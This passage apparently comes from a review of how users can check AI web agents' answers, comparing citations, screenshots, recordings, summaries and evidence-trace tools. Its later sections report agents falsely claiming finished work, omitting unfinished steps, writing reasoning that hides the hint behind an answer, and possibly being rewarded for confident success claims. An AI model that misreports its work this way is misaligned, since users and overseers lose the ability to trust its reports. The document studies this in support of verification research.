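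Some agents may not have read the qualifications themselves. GPT Luna 5.6 opened only 95 of the 496 documents it cited (19%) and relied on search-result extracts, typically about 585 characters long, for the rest. Claude Sonnet 5 opened 34 of the 1,458 it cited (2%). So a citation doesn't prove that the agent opened the page. Both models were research agents with a search tool. An agent that operates a browser has to load a page to act on it, but it could still cite other pages from search results alone.

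When Singha Roy and colleagues gave the models the full documents and told them to match their claims to the evidence, the share of claims scoring 3 or more fell from 29% to 12% for GPT Luna 5.6 and from 61% to 25% for Claude Sonnet 5.

### Archived copies and links to passages

Automatic checks can remove most dead links before the user sees them. Rao and colleagues gave three models a tool that tests an address and looks it up in the Wayback Machine. The share of links that failed the test fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Between 10% and 20% of addresses remained uncertain, often because the site blocked automated visitors or required payment. The tool tests only whether a page exists, not whether it supports the claim.

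An archived copy can show what was on a page before it changed or vanished, if the archive saved it at about the right time. Archived copies are much less useful for search results. The archive's software visits an address without the agent's cookies, login or filters, so it is unlikely to have saved the same list of apartments that the agent saw.

Saving a copy of each cited page when the agent answers lets users check what the page said then, even if it changes later. Gou and colleagues did this for every page cited in their benchmark, though people had to save some pages by hand because the websites blocked the software. Their program opened each address afresh, so it would have lost any filter that the agent had applied but the address didn't contain. A copy saved from the agent's own browser would keep those filters.

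Text-fragment links help users find the evidence on a long page. The address ends with a few words from the passage, and a browser that supports these links scrolls to those words and highlights them. If the words have changed, the page usually opens at the top with nothing highlighted. Such a link can take the user to a rent or an opening time, but it can't switch on a filter or choose a city. In the Detroit search, it could highlight the rent at 10 Ferris St. without showing where the agent had looked.

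## What does a screenshot establish?

A screenshot shows what was in the browser window at one moment, including any search terms and filters in view. Unlike a link, it doesn't depend on the website to load the page again. If a landlord later raises the rent on a listing or the site removes its student filter, the screenshot stays the same.

*EVIDENT* (Nam, Cho and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 220 tasks on real English and Korean websites and judged each answer only against screenshots from the run, without reopening the site. In one example, a user asked what the health site WebMD says about burnout. The agent answered that WebMD recognises burnout as a real medical condition and offers resources for managing it. The screenshots showed only a keyword search with results such as "Diabetes Burnout" and "Parental Burnout", and the statement the agent attributed to WebMD never appeared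 on screen.

The best agent in the test, built on Google's Gemini, appeared to complete 83.2% of the tasks. The screenshots contained the evidence the task called for and supported the answer's main claims in only 48.6% of tasks. In 12.7%, the agent never brought the necessary evidence onto the screen, and in 21.8% it did but claimed more than the evidence showed. So about two in five of its plausible answers included something a user couldn't confirm from the screenshots.

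Some of the two in five may still be true, because a correct answer from memory would also fail this test. The agents received some text about each page along with the picture, so they may have read a few of the missing facts in that text. The judge was a language model, which agreed with human labels on 91% of the 126 runs that people checked.

In the Detroit run, a screenshot of the results page would probably show the mistake. If the top of the page was in view, the location box would read "Highland Park", and a user who knows the area could spot this in seconds. No screenshot from the run could show whether Detroit had a cheaper student apartment, because the agent never searched there. Zhang and colleagues criticise screenshots because the user can look at the page but can't change the city and see new results.

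### What is outside the picture

A screenshot usually shows only the part of the page visible in the browser window. If the agent had scrolled down to the listing at 10 Ferris St., the location box might be above the top edge. The student filter might be inside a closed menu, with only a button marked "Filters (1)" in view. Many sites also load more listings only when a visitor scrolls, so even a full-page screenshot would leave out listings that hadn't loaded.

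*VeriCUA* (2026), a paper about checking agents that use computers, describes a shopping run that ended on a screen of cheap shoes. The paper's checking program also read the page's accessibility tree, a structured list of page elements that browsers build for screen readers. The tree showed that the page was a keyword search, not the shop's category page, and listed prices above the limit. A user with only the final screenshot would have had little reason to doubt the result.

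Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in a separate paper also called *VeriCUA*, point out that an application can look identical in two screenshots but be in different states, for example when edits haven't been saved. If an agent types a new delivery address into an account page, the page may look the same before and after the shop saves it. To check that the address was saved, the user has to reload the page or find a confirmation message.

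A step can also succeed without appearing in any screenshot. *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026), a benchmark of how well agents recover from errors, instructs its automatic judge not to infer failure just because no screenshot clearly shows a completed operation. The agent may have used a tool whose output is in the log. The judge must also give no credit for a claim that appears only in the agent's final message.

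### When the software takes the picture

The timing of a screenshot can matter as much as how much of the page it includes. Magentic-UI takes screenshots at regular intervals, so it may capture a page that is still loading. The screenshot might then show a blank panel or the previous search results.

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues found this fault while preparing finished runs for their follow-up study. Magentic-UI had taken some screenshots before the page loaded. In other cases the agent cited text that it had never scrolled to, so no screenshot showed it. An agent can do this because its software may pass it text from the whole page, not just the visible part.

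The researchers fixed both faults by capturing replacement screenshots from the websites by hand. Their participants therefore saw better screenshots than Magentic-UI had produced, while an ordinary user would have encountered the faults. A replacement also shows the page as it was when the researchers visited, which may differ from what the agent read.

Even well-timed screenshots leave out what happened between them. Suppose the agent ticks the student filter, and the site clears it a second later when the new results load. If one screenshot is taken before the tick and the next after the site clears it, both show an empty box. A user might wrongly conclude that the agent never ticked the box.

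### When the description and the picture disagree

Most interfaces present screenshots next to a written list of the agent's actions, so a user can compare the two. Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Users Check?*, observed eight people doing this with three agents: Manus, ChatGPT agent and Browser Use. Each participant worked through five tasks in a 45-minute session:

- planning a trip
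- filling an online cart with pizza ingredients
- turning scanned invoices into a spreadsheet and emailing it
- editing an image
- playing the cooking game Overcooked

The participants checked every step of the first task to get used to the agent. In the other four tasks, they waited until the agent finished, then thought aloud as they judged the result and searched for errors.

In the most frequent agent error, the action in the written list did not match the one in the screenshot. In the travel task, for instance, the list recorded a click on July 4 as the start date, but the screenshot showed July 9 selected. A user who read only the list would have approved a trip on the wrong dates. The paper gives no count for this error, and its sample of eight people and three agents is too small to show how common the error is elsewhere.

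When the two records conflict, the screenshot is usually more reliable because it comes from the browser. However, a screenshot taken just before the click took effect would still show the old date. The next screenshot, or the confirmation page if there is one, should show whether the date changed.

Participants usually began by comparing the final screenshot with the result they expected. If it looked wrong, they skimmed the whole history, either by reading the list of actions or by sliding through the screenshots. They then returned to the beginning and went through the steps one at a time, reading each description and the agent's reasoning beside the matching screenshot. Once they found the faulty step, they typically told the agent how to correct it and waited while it redid the rest.

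Participants then looked for an error in 35 of the 40 trials. In five trials they failed to identify an error. Two of these were hotel bookings in which it was unclear what counted as an error. For example, one agent had chosen a slightly more expensive hotel with better transport links. The other three were Overcooked games. Participants could see that the result was odd, but they missed the first mistake because the agent kept playing and they expected it to correct itself.

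Two people skipped most of the steps and went straight to the key moments of the game because they knew Overcooked well.

Starting with the final image saves time when the error is visible there. In the Detroit run, a user who doesn't notice the place name would probably never open the earlier images. The participants in this study also knew they were there to find errors, so they were probably more thorough than people at home would be.

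### One image, all of them, or a selection

A single final image is quick to check, but the deciding evidence may appear much earlier in the run. In another run from *VeriCUA*, a phone agent had to choose a park and gave an answer that read well, but a map on the screen 18 steps before the end showed a closer park than the one the agent chose. Two of the three automatic judges passed the answer.

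Later steps can also hide an early mistake. *AgentHorizon* (2026), which tests automatic judges on long computer tasks, describes a run in which the agent had to draw a shape, recolour it and export the file. The agent recoloured and exported the shape as requested, which made the whole run look successful, but it had drawn the shape incorrectly. A reader would find the mistake only by comparing the shape with the original request.

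Keeping every image solves this problem but gives the user a lot to look through. The Detroit run would produce about 14 screenshots at one per step, and many would be nearly identical. One run in *AgentHorizon* has 195 steps. The interface's layout affects how hard the images are to search. Zhou and colleagues tried nine agent systems and found three common designs. Some systems link each step in a list to its screenshot, and some write the agent's activity onto the images and add a sliding progress bar. Others only play back the images, with no written log, so the user has to work out what the agent was trying to do.

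A selection of screenshots is shorter, but it leaves out whatever the person or program choosing the images thought unimportant. For the Detroit run, one screenshot showing the location, filter, sort order and top listing would be enough to expose the error. A selection made to support the answer might show only the listing's photograph and rent. A language model can choose the images, but it may repeat the agent's misunderstanding.

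Users may not look at every image even in a short set. In their follow-up study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues picked out the screenshots that best supported each part of the answer. When one piece of evidence came with several screenshots, five of the twelve participants didn't view them all. Four participants cited the presence of evidence when they accepted a wrong answer. One had seen the information they would have relied on themselves and took that as confirmation.

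### Boxes, arrows and highlights

Interfaces often mark the relevant part of a screenshot because a busy web page can contain hundreds of words. Five of the twelve people in the first Magentic-UI study asked for highlights or annotations on the screenshots. In the team's third study, one participant struggled to find a small piece of information on a crowded, unmarked screenshot. Another said they might have missed a detail without the marking.

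Marks can show where the agent acted. Magentic-UI's live view, for example, draws a rectangle around the element the agent is targeting and a dot where it clicks. *ReUseIt* (Liu, Sra and colleagues, 2026), a study of repeated web tasks, describes an agent on Booking.com that tried to add adults by pressing the "+" beside "children". A dot on the wrong button would make that mistake easy to see, but it wouldn't show whether the site accepted the click.

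Other marks show which words or settings support the answer, and these depend on someone's interpretation. In the two later Magentic-UI studies, the researchers made the annotations by hand and followed the agent's account even where it was wrong, marking a requirement as met whenever the agent said it was. They did this to imitate an automatic system that relies on the agent's log.

Boxes on a screenshot can mislead users. In the Detroit screenshot, a box labeled "Detroit search" around the location would lead a hurried user to accept "Highland Park" without reading it. Accurate boxes around the student filter and the price sort could do almost as much harm by drawing attention away from the location. A program may also try to mark text that doesn't exist. Zhang and colleagues found that the language model in HANSEL sometimes treated its own reasoning as page content and picked out snippets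 that weren't visible on the page.

Interfaces can also hide useful annotations. To reduce clutter, the display in the third Magentic-UI study showed only the annotations for the item the user had selected. One participant kept forgetting to deselect an item, which left the other annotations hidden. A user can guard against these problems by finding each condition of the request, such as the city, in the unmarked screenshot before turning on the annotations.

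### Recordings and saved pages

A session recording is a video of the agent's screen. It can show a menu opening, a filter switching itself off or a page failing to respond, all of which may happen between two screenshots. Like a screenshot, it captures only what was visible on the screen, so it omits text that the agent never scrolled to.

Liu and colleagues gave recordings of failed runs to six employees of a large company, who all used language models daily. Each person reviewed three runs, with the task description and a written list of the agent's planned steps. All six found problems, such as filters that the agent hadn't applied and a search button it hadn't finished clicking. They often paused and replayed the video, and some switched between it and the written steps.

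The participants spent between 867 and 973 seconds finding the problems, or roughly five minutes per run. Even then they were unsure about some causes. One couldn't tell whether the agent or the website had caused a search box to fail. Another couldn't work out why the agent had selected an article that they hadn't seen anywhere on the page.

These people also knew in advance that every run had failed. The study shows that a recording can help someone diagnose a known failure, but not that users would notice an error behind a plausible answer.

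A saved page copy stores the page's text and code instead of a picture. The user can search it for a word, scroll past what the original window showed and sometimes read text inside a closed menu. In the shoe example, a saved copy could have let the user find the prices above the limit. But menus and buttons may stop working without a connection to the website, and a user with several copies has to search each one for the relevant part.

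A screen recording or a saved page can hold more private data than a few chosen screenshots. A recording of an agent in someone's email account might show the subject lines of unrelated messages as the agent scrolls past them. A saved page might contain an address or account number that never appeared on screen. The user can check and crop a screenshot before sharing it, but checking a ten-minute video or a page's hidden text for personal details takes much longer.

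## Can a generated summary stand in for the record?

A generated summary is quicker to read than a log or a set of screenshots. Most users get one without asking, because an agent's final message usually describes the run as well as giving the answer. But a language model writes the summary and can omit steps, get them wrong or describe steps that never happened.

### Reasoning, account and justification

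Models write three kinds of text about a run. Before each action, the model writes its reasoning. After the agent finishes, the same model or another one writes an account of what the agent did and usually adds a justification for the answer. The closing message often mixes the account and the justification.

All three can read well and still be false. In the Detroit run, the agent searched Highland Park instead of Detroit but set up the rest of the search correctly. Suppose it reported at the end that it had searched Apartments.com for student housing in Detroit, sorted the results by price from low to high, and found 10 Ferris St. at the top. Only the city would be wrong. A user who spot-checked the student filter or the sort order would find it correct and might then trust the rest.

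The justification would be that 10 Ferris St. is the cheapest because it comes first in a list sorted by price. That is true of the list the agent had, but the list covers the wrong city.

The reasoning could be false in a less obvious way. Before setting the location, the model might have written that Highland Park was a Detroit neighbourhood popular with students, when it had picked the name only because that was the first option in a drop-down list. A user who read this would be misled about why the model chose Highland Park, but would still see the name.

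A user can check the account against the log and the justification against the web pages. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, a summary describes a product as meeting every condition, although the agent had failed to apply the right filters and missed a better option. The user can find that out only by going back to the run. The reasoning is harder to check because a log shows what the model wrote and did but not why, which researchers have to test with experiments.

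### Does the reasoning match what produced the answer?

The first experiments, in 2023, used quiz questions. Turpin and colleagues added a bias to the question, such as an answer suggested by a supposed expert. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that the models' answers shifted towards the bias, but their written reasoning never mentioned it.

In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), Lanham, Chen and colleagues had a model reason through eight sets of multiple-choice questions, then cut the reasoning short after each sentence and asked for an answer. If the answer stayed the same with most of the reasoning missing, it was probably fixed before the model wrote the rest. The reasoning changed the answer less than 10% of the time on three of the sets, but more than 60% of the time on a set of algebra problems.

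The researchers also planted mistakes in the model's reasoning. One question asked for 24% of 30%, which is 7.2%. They changed 24% to 20% partway through, so the model calculated 6%. That wasn't among the options, and the model chose 4.67% instead of 7.2%. In that case, the model was clearly using what it had written.

Lanham and colleagues found that larger models gave less faithful reasoning on most of the tasks they tested. *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy* (2024) questioned that conclusion. A larger model may already hold the relevant knowledge, so its answer would stay the same when the reasoning was cut short, even if that reasoning accurately described how to reach the answer.

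In newer studies, researchers ask a model the same question with and without a hint that points to a particular answer, such as a note that a professor favours option B. If the model switches to B when given the hint, the hint presumably caused the switch, and a faithful explanation should mention it. Young reports that in a 2025 study by Chen and colleagues, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint only 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%.

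Young repeated the test on 12 open-weight models, which anyone can download, using 498 questions and six kinds of hint. The reasoning acknowledged the hint in 39.7% of cases for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash, the lowest rate of any model, and 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, the highest. Among the kinds of hint, the rate was lowest (35.5%) when the model was staying consistent with an earlier answer.

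The rates depend on how the researcher decides whether a model has acknowledged a hint. Young applied three methods to the same 10,276 cases, and the overall rates differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. For hints that appealed to the user's or an expert's opinion, two of the methods agreed barely more often than chance would predict, with a kappa of 0.06.

These rates describe the model's reasoning, which many products shorten or hide. Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, compared the reasoning with the answer text that a user would see. In 10,506 cases where a model had followed a misleading hint, words related to the hint appeared as follows:

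- in both the reasoning and the answer in 32.4% of cases
- only in the reasoning in 55.4%
- only in the answer in 0.5%
- in neither in 11.8%

About two-thirds of the answers gave the user no sign of the hint. DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, the model with the most faithful reasoning in Young's other study, was among the worst here. In 92.5% of cases, it mentioned the hint in its reasoning but not in its answer. A model can therefore write fairly faithful reasoning and still give the user a justification that leaves out the real cause.

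Young counted keywords, which is a rough method. It would miss a model's paraphrase of the hint, and a long piece of reasoning might contain a word such as "source" or "pattern" by coincidence.

None of these experiments used web agents, but web pages contain things that could act as hints, such as sponsored listings and "best seller" badges. *CAVEAT* (2026) tested shopping agents on sites designed to steer them. A review of 200 runs found that agents often said they had searched enough, whether they had searched widely or compared only a few visible products. In a harder version of the test, GPT-5.6 Sol failed 50 times. Each time it stopped on the first of 88 pages of results and bought a product that met the basic requirements but wasn't the best one.

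### Reports of work that never happened

An agent's account of its actions is easier to test than its reasoning, because researchers can compare the account with the log. *AgentDecept* (2026), which tests agents under pressure, describes a run in which Gemini 3.1 Pro was asked to clear a Gmail inbox. It used up its query quota without deleting anything, then reported that it had deleted every eligible thread. In another run, Claude Sonnet 4.5 added the requested songs on Spotify but gave up on the removals after a warning that they could affect its future eligibility. It marked the task complete and reported only the additions. Everything in that report was true, so a user would notice the omission only by comparing the report with the original request.

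The researchers chose those cases as illustrations, so the cases don't show how often agents do this. Other studies have counted false claims of success by web agents, though mostly under conditions designed to make the agents fail. *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions* (2026) interfered with the agents' environment. In one task, Gemini 3.1 Pro submitted a return to Amazon and received a forged message that the request had succeeded. It declared the task finished without checking the order's status.

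A user who took "done" as evidence of success in the altered runs would have been wrong more often than right with any of the six agents that worked from a page's text. Four of the agents declared completion in 99% to 100% of these runs, and 54% to 85% of the runs they declared complete had failed. Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 declared completion in only about 65% of runs, but 55% and 58% of those had failed too.

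*StressWeb* (2026) compared web agents' claims with their results on normal and altered websites. Agents misjudged their success even on the normal sites. In the worst altered condition, they claimed 5.3 times as many successes as they achieved.

Ordinary failure rates are probably lower, but agents also make false claims when nobody has tampered with anything. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, gave 12 recent models long but feasible jobs, such as checking a folder of mathematical proofs or looking for security problems in a billing service. They asked each agent to review the files and report how it had scoped the review. They then used the log to work out which files the agent had seen, leniently counting a file if the agent had seen even one line of it.

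Agents missed at least one file in 774 of the 1,140 runs (67.9%). In their final reports on those incomplete runs, they explicitly claimed a full review 52.8% of the time, didn't mention the gap 27.5% of the time, and disclosed it only 19.6% of the time. The combined rate of false claims and undisclosed gaps ranged from 59.0% for Claude Opus 5 to 96.2% for GPT-5.6 Luna.

The false claims hid defects that Smyth and colleagues had planted in the files. Agents that wrongly claimed a full review missed 58.2% of these defects, compared with 32.4% for agents that had seen part of every file.

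The 80.4% rate of misleading reports shouldn't be applied to web searches. It comes from file reviews, and the researchers chose large, awkward collections because smaller ones didn't reliably produce the behaviour. But a web agent could easily make the same kind of false claim. It might read the first page of apartment listings and report that it had compared all of them.

Reports from everyday work contain fewer false claims, but still many. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) sampled 435 reports from real conversations between developers and coding agents and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37.24% of them. Some of these claims may have been true, because the count includes claims that went further than the log could support.

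In a separate set of 339 claims that agents admitted were wrong or unsupported after users challenged them, 69.3% overstated success. In one case, the agent reported that a repair would ensure a database's missing tables existed. The agent had made the repair, but it discarded every instruction for creating the tables. The developer found out only by restarting the server and seeing the same errors. Resolving a challenged claim took an average of 4.3 more messages from the user and 12.71 minutes of the agent's working time.

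Smyth and colleagues suggest that training may cause some of this. If the people or programs that grade a model's work see mainly the final report, a confident claim of success can earn the same reward as doing the job, with much less effort. They didn't test this explanation, but they note that OpenAI gave a similar one for false claims by its o3 model. OpenAI reported reducing the problem by training on impossible tasks and rewarding honest admissions of failure. The later GPT-5.6 models were still misleading in 93.6% of their incomplete file reviews.

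Admissions of failure seem more trustworthy than claims of success. *AgentSWE* (2026), a test in which coding agents build other agents, compared the builders' final reports with the logs. It found contradictions in nine reports, all of which claimed completion, and none in the 21 reports that admitted partial completion or failure. The numbers are small, but an agent has little to gain from inventing a failure.

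An agent's claim that it finished a task can still be some evidence that it did. In *BABA-Bench* (2026), which tests agents that handle long cases for patients, 717 closing summaries clearly claimed that the case was complete. That claim was wrong in 233 of them (32%) because the agent had missed a required outcome. This error rate may be acceptable for a restaurant suggestion, but not for a medical case.

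### Three ways to condense a run

Even a summary that accurately reflects the log can help or hinder a user, depending on what it includes. In their follow-up study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tested three designs with twelve people, eight of whom had taken part in the first Magentic-UI study.

- The flowchart showed the agent's main actions as boxes joined by arrows.
- The cited text explained the answer in a short passage, with underlined phrases that opened the supporting screenshots.
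- The checklist listed what had to be true for the answer to be correct and ticked each requirement that the agent had met. A second list gave the assumptions the agent had made.

Participants imagined that they had given the agent a task and come back to find it finished. They saw the answer and one of the three displays, and could also open the full log. They judged the answer correct or incorrect, or chose "insufficient information", which the researchers accepted as right for some tasks. Each participant judged three answers per display, two wrong and one right.

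| | Flowchart | Cited text | Checklist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on wrong answers | 39% | 52% | 65% |
| Accuracy on right answers | 92% | 83% | 100% |
| Accuracy overall | 57% | 63% | 77% |
| Time on wrong answers | 427 s | 294 s | 542 s |
| Time on right answers | 320 s | 574 s | 492 s |
| Time overall | 391 s | 390 s | 525 s |

The checklist was the most accurate and the slowest overall, although the cited text took longer when the answer was right. The times include thinking aloud and filling in the response form, so people at home would probably be faster.

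The ranking is tentative because the displays were tested on different tasks, and the checklist's tasks may have been easier. The percentages for wrong answers also correspond to 9, 12 and 15 correct judgements out of 23, so the best and worst displays differ by only six judgements.

The hand-made displays repeated the agent's errors, so an item on the checklist could be ticked wrongly, but they did not contain the mistakes a language model might make when condensing a log. A product that generates its summaries automatically could therefore do worse.

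### When a wrong answer has a reasonable process

The six participants who accepted a wrong answer because the process looked reasonable gave similar explanations. One wrote that "the steps it followed from the plan seem logical". Another thought the agent had started logically by visiting the website and its directory of people. A third reasoned that they could have followed a similar process themselves.

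Comparing the agent's steps with the ones you would take is a sensible test, and it sometimes worked. One participant rejected an answer because the task depended on reviews by people with children, and the agent had no step for checking whether a reviewer had a child. A summary of the steps can reveal that a whole step is missing.

The test fails when the agent chose the right step but carried it out badly. A flowchart of the Detroit run might have four boxes: search for apartments in Detroit, apply the student filter, sort by price, report the first result. A careful person would take the same steps, but the agent entered or selected the wrong place in the first one. The flowchart would not show this mistake because it describes what the agent meant to do. A longer summary has the same weakness if it adds more intentions but not the settings the agent used.

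This may be why the flowchart had the lowest accuracy on wrong answers, although the different tasks could also explain it. Zhang and colleagues also warn that a plausible explanation may make people think less carefully about the answer.

Participants had the opposite complaint about the checklist, which showed whether the agent had met each requirement but not how it got there. One participant said the context was "very torn apart", and another found the list "too discrete and not visual enough". Three had similar trouble finding their place in the cited text. One of them explained that an early error makes everything after it unreliable, which is hard to see when a summary presents the steps in a different order.

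Participants went back to the full log to recover the context eight times with the checklist, four times with the flowchart and twice with the cited text. The extra visits probably account for some of the longer times with the checklist. They may also have made participants more accurate, in which case the checklist helped partly because people using it consulted the log, which was a better record. The researchers later built an interface that linked the checklist directly to the log.

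The participants seem to have understood the trade-off. On average, they preferred all three condensed displays to the full Magentic-UI display, but they ranked the full display first and the flowchart last when asked which would best help them check an answer. Opinions varied widely, and at least one participant ranked the checklist last on each question.

### What summaries do well

A summary of a few sentences can remind a returning user what they asked for, which websites the agent used and what it found, so they can decide whether to check the answer more closely. Four participants in the team's first study valued summaries because they helped them reorient themselves when they came back to a task in progress.

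Summaries can also turn a vague request into a checklist. "The cheapest student apartment in Detroit" contains at least three requirements: the city, the type of housing and the lowest price. A program can write that list from the request before the agent starts, so the agent's later mistakes can't affect it. Marking each requirement as met is less reliable because it depends on what happened in the run. If a program ticks "Detroit" because the agent's reasoning mentions Detroit, the checklist will be wrong when the agent entered a different city. If the program instead shows the text from the location box beside the requirement, the user can see the mismatch.

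The study's participants especially valued being told what the agent had not found. One ranked the checklist first because it did this, and said the other two displays gave an impression of confidence even when there was none. Participants also wanted to know whether the agent had found evidence against a requirement or had found nothing either way, because the two call for different responses. For example, a user can reject an apartment if a page shows it is outside Detroit, but has to look up the rent or ring the landlord if no page gives it.

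In the aquarium task, a summary with the line "youth price: not found, estimated" would have told participants which number to check.

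## How is an evidence trace built, and what does it leave out?

An evidence trace takes the user to the web pages behind an answer instead of describing them. To build one, software has to identify which pages mattered, find the important words on each, and restore each page to the state the agent left it in. Zhang and colleagues built HANSEL to do this from an agent's full log.

### From a log to a few pages

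HANSEL first converts the log to a standard format, because agent programs store their logs differently. The browser-use program that produced the test runs keeps a tree of operations, each with an identifier, a name, and start and end times. The HAL Generalist Agent keeps a plain sequence of messages. Both record the same cycle of observing, reasoning and acting, so HANSEL can turn either log into a list of steps.

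It then groups consecutive steps at the same address into page visits, P(T) = ⟨p₁, …, pₘ⟩. The goal is to find the evidence pages, E(T) ⊆ P(T), and a set of snippets S(p) for each evidence page p. The snippets are necessary because an agent may do several things at one address, such as typing in a search box, scrolling, setting a filter and changing the sort order. If only the sort order affected the answer, that should be the only snippet.

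A language model, GPT-5.4, makes the selection. It receives the user's question, the agent's final answer and the page visits with all their steps. Zhang and colleagues instruct it to find the smallest set of pages and steps that a reader needs to trace or check how the agent reached its answer. The main rules are:

- Copy the agent's answer exactly, without correcting it.
- Keep the latest step that shows a completed search or filter, and drop the typing and clicking that led to it.
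- Drop home pages, cookie notices, blocked pages, repeated information and any plan the agent abandoned.
- Copy the shortest exact text for each snippet, such as the search query, the selected value of a setting or the supporting words.
- List the pages in the order the agent visited them, or return an empty list if no step contains evidence.

For each page, the model returns its address, a short title, a description of what the agent did there, and the snippets with their step numbers. The model must copy the snippets from the log, but it writes the titles and descriptions itself, so these can be wrong in the same ways as a summary.

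### Correcting the Detroit search

HANSEL opens each evidence page in a working browser inside its own window. Zhang and colleagues first tried iframes, a standard way to embed one web page in another, but many websites block them. HANSEL then replays the agent's actions on the page, such as clicking, scrolling and selecting filters, and highlights the snippets in red. Users can view the pages together in a grid or go through them one at a time beside a timeline.

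For the Detroit search, HANSEL reduced the agent's six page visits to three evidence pages. The restored pages keep the agent's location, student filter and price sort. A user who notices "Highland Park" can type "Detroit" into the location box on the same page, and the cheapest student apartment in Detroit should then appear at the top of the new results.

The user has checked and corrected the answer without setting up the search again or rerunning the agent. The correction works only if the site keeps the filter and sort order when the location changes, and it finds the cheapest apartment available now, not at the time of the run.

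### How often HANSEL picks the right pages

Zhang and colleagues applied HANSEL to the 96 runs whose evidence they had labelled by hand. The counts of correct, superfluous and missed pages below are calculated from their totals and rates.

| | AssistantBench | Online-Mind2Web | All 96 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled evidence pages | 36 | 175 | 211 |
| Pages HANSEL returned | 39 | 188 | 227 |
| Correct pages | 32 | 150 | 182 |
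| Superfluous pages | 7 | 38 | 45 |
| Missed pages | 4 | 25 | 29 |
| Page precision | 0.821 | 0.798 | 0.802 |
| Page recall | 0.889 | 0.857 | 0.863 |
| Page F1 | 0.853 | 0.826 | 0.831 |
| Snippet precision | 0.788 | 0.844 | 0.838 |

The agents made 497 page visits, so HANSEL cut the number of pages to look at by 54%, from about five per run to just over two. It added roughly one unneeded page for every two runs, which would take a user little time to check. A missed page is more serious because the error might be on it. The 29 missed pages came from at most 29 runs, so HANSEL found every labelled page in at least 67 of the 96 runs.

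Zhang and colleagues describe two kinds of extraction error. In one, the model chose a page that was related to the task but hadn't contributed to the answer. For the Detroit search, this might be a guide to student neighbourhoods that the agent opened but didn't use. In the other, the model took a snippet from its own reasoning instead of the page. A program could catch many of these snippets by searching for each one in the logged copy of the page.

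Of the 532 snippets HANSEL extracted, 86 (about one in six) were invalid. The evaluation didn't measure snippet recall, so we don't know how many important settings HANSEL failed to highlight. HANSEL could return the right results page without marking the location box and still get full credit for the page. In the Detroit search, the user would then have to notice the wrong city without help.

The scores also depend on what counts as evidence. The researchers' labels followed nearly the same rules as the model's instructions, so leaving out an abandoned plan didn't lower HANSEL's scores. The runs were short, and selecting evidence from a run that lasts hours could be much harder.

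### Citing part of a page

HANSEL looks for evidence after the agent has answered. *PAGEGUIDE* (Nguyen, Truong and colleagues, 2026) describes a Chrome extension in which the model cites its evidence as it writes the answer. The extension first numbers every visible or interactive element on the page and records its text, type and position.

When a user asks about the current page, the model attaches an element number and an exact phrase to each factual claim. For example, if the user asks when a recreation centre closes on Friday, the answer might cite element 45 and the words "Fri 21 Rec Center 4-9p". Clicking the citation scrolls the page to that element and highlights it. The number identifies the right element when a phrase appears more than once, as a rent of $850 might on a page of apartments.

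For a task that covers several pages, PageGuide proposes one step at a time and saves evidence along the way. The final answer cites this evidence, so the user can check the answer afterwards as well as take part during the run.

Maps, charts and photographs often have no text element to cite. In these cases, PageGuide sends a screenshot and a short instruction to a model, which returns the positions of up to five boxes, ellipses, arrows or lines. If the user asked for parking near a hall, the extension could draw boxes around the hall and the car park, with an arrow between them. These marks are the model's interpretation of the picture, so a box could be around the wrong building.

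Nguyen and colleagues tested PageGuide with Gemini 3 Flash and compared its evidence with evidence that people had labelled.

| | One page | Several pages |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 70% | 67% |
| Evidence precision | 0.70 | 0.47 |
| Evidence recall | 0.60 | 0.53 |
| Evidence F1 | 0.65 | 0.49 |

On tasks that covered several pages, more than half of the evidence PageGuide cited was wrong or unnecessary, and it missed almost half of what it should have cited. The two sets had only ten and twelve tasks, so the scores are rough.

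They also can't be compared directly with HANSEL's page F1 of 0.831, which measures how well it chooses the right few visits from about five. The pages in PageGuide's single-page tasks typically contained more than 10,000 words and 3,800 elements, and the researchers chose them because the evidence was hard to find.

PageGuide sometimes answers from outside the page. If the page lacks the answer, the researchers instruct the model to say so and encourage it to answer from general knowledge, with links to real sources. The warning helps, but users should treat those links differently from the numbered citations, because the model may have recalled the address from memory or invented it.

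### Keeping the options an agent rejected

Atlas, the viewer that Suh and colleagues built for long research runs, keeps much of what HANSEL removes. It displays a run as a tree, with the research goal at the root and each node below it representing one turn by the agent. Branches show the options that the agent pursued, put off or ruled out, and the reasons it gave.

The tree also connects the agent's decisions to its outputs, such as papers, hypotheses, experiments and findings. A researcher can trace a finding to the experiment behind it and see how that step was meant to serve the original goal. Atlas labels the links between outputs to show, for example, that a finding supports one hypothesis and contradicts another. The tree can help a user see why the agent chose one direction over another, which HANSEL's short list of pages may not explain.

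In the 28 runs that the researchers generated for their user study, the trees averaged 16 turns, 22 deferred options and six ruled-out options. Six participants later used Atlas in their own work for about a week. One had gathered from the chat summary that an experiment had run successfully, but the tree showed that the agent had failed to retrieve the intended dataset.

The agent writes the account of its own decisions, so its stated reasons may not be its real ones. In two of the five phases of each research cycle, the instructions ask it for two or three deferred options, so it may have listed some of the 22 options just to meet that requirement.

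### What a good trace leaves out

The instructions for HANSEL's model include the line "Evidence does not need to establish that the final answer is correct." Without this rule, the model might look only for proof of a correct answer and leave out the Highland Park page, which is the one the user needs. An accurate trace of a wrong answer leads to the pages that produced the mistake, but the user still has to recognise the mistake.

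Some mistakes are harder to recognise because HANSEL removes the steps around them. Suppose the agent first searched for Detroit, got an error page, and tried Highland Park instead. The model should drop the failed attempt, so the trace would start with Highland Park and wouldn't show why the agent switched. If an official website blocked the agent and it used an old blog post instead, the trace would show only the blog post. The user might wrongly assume the agent never tried the official site.

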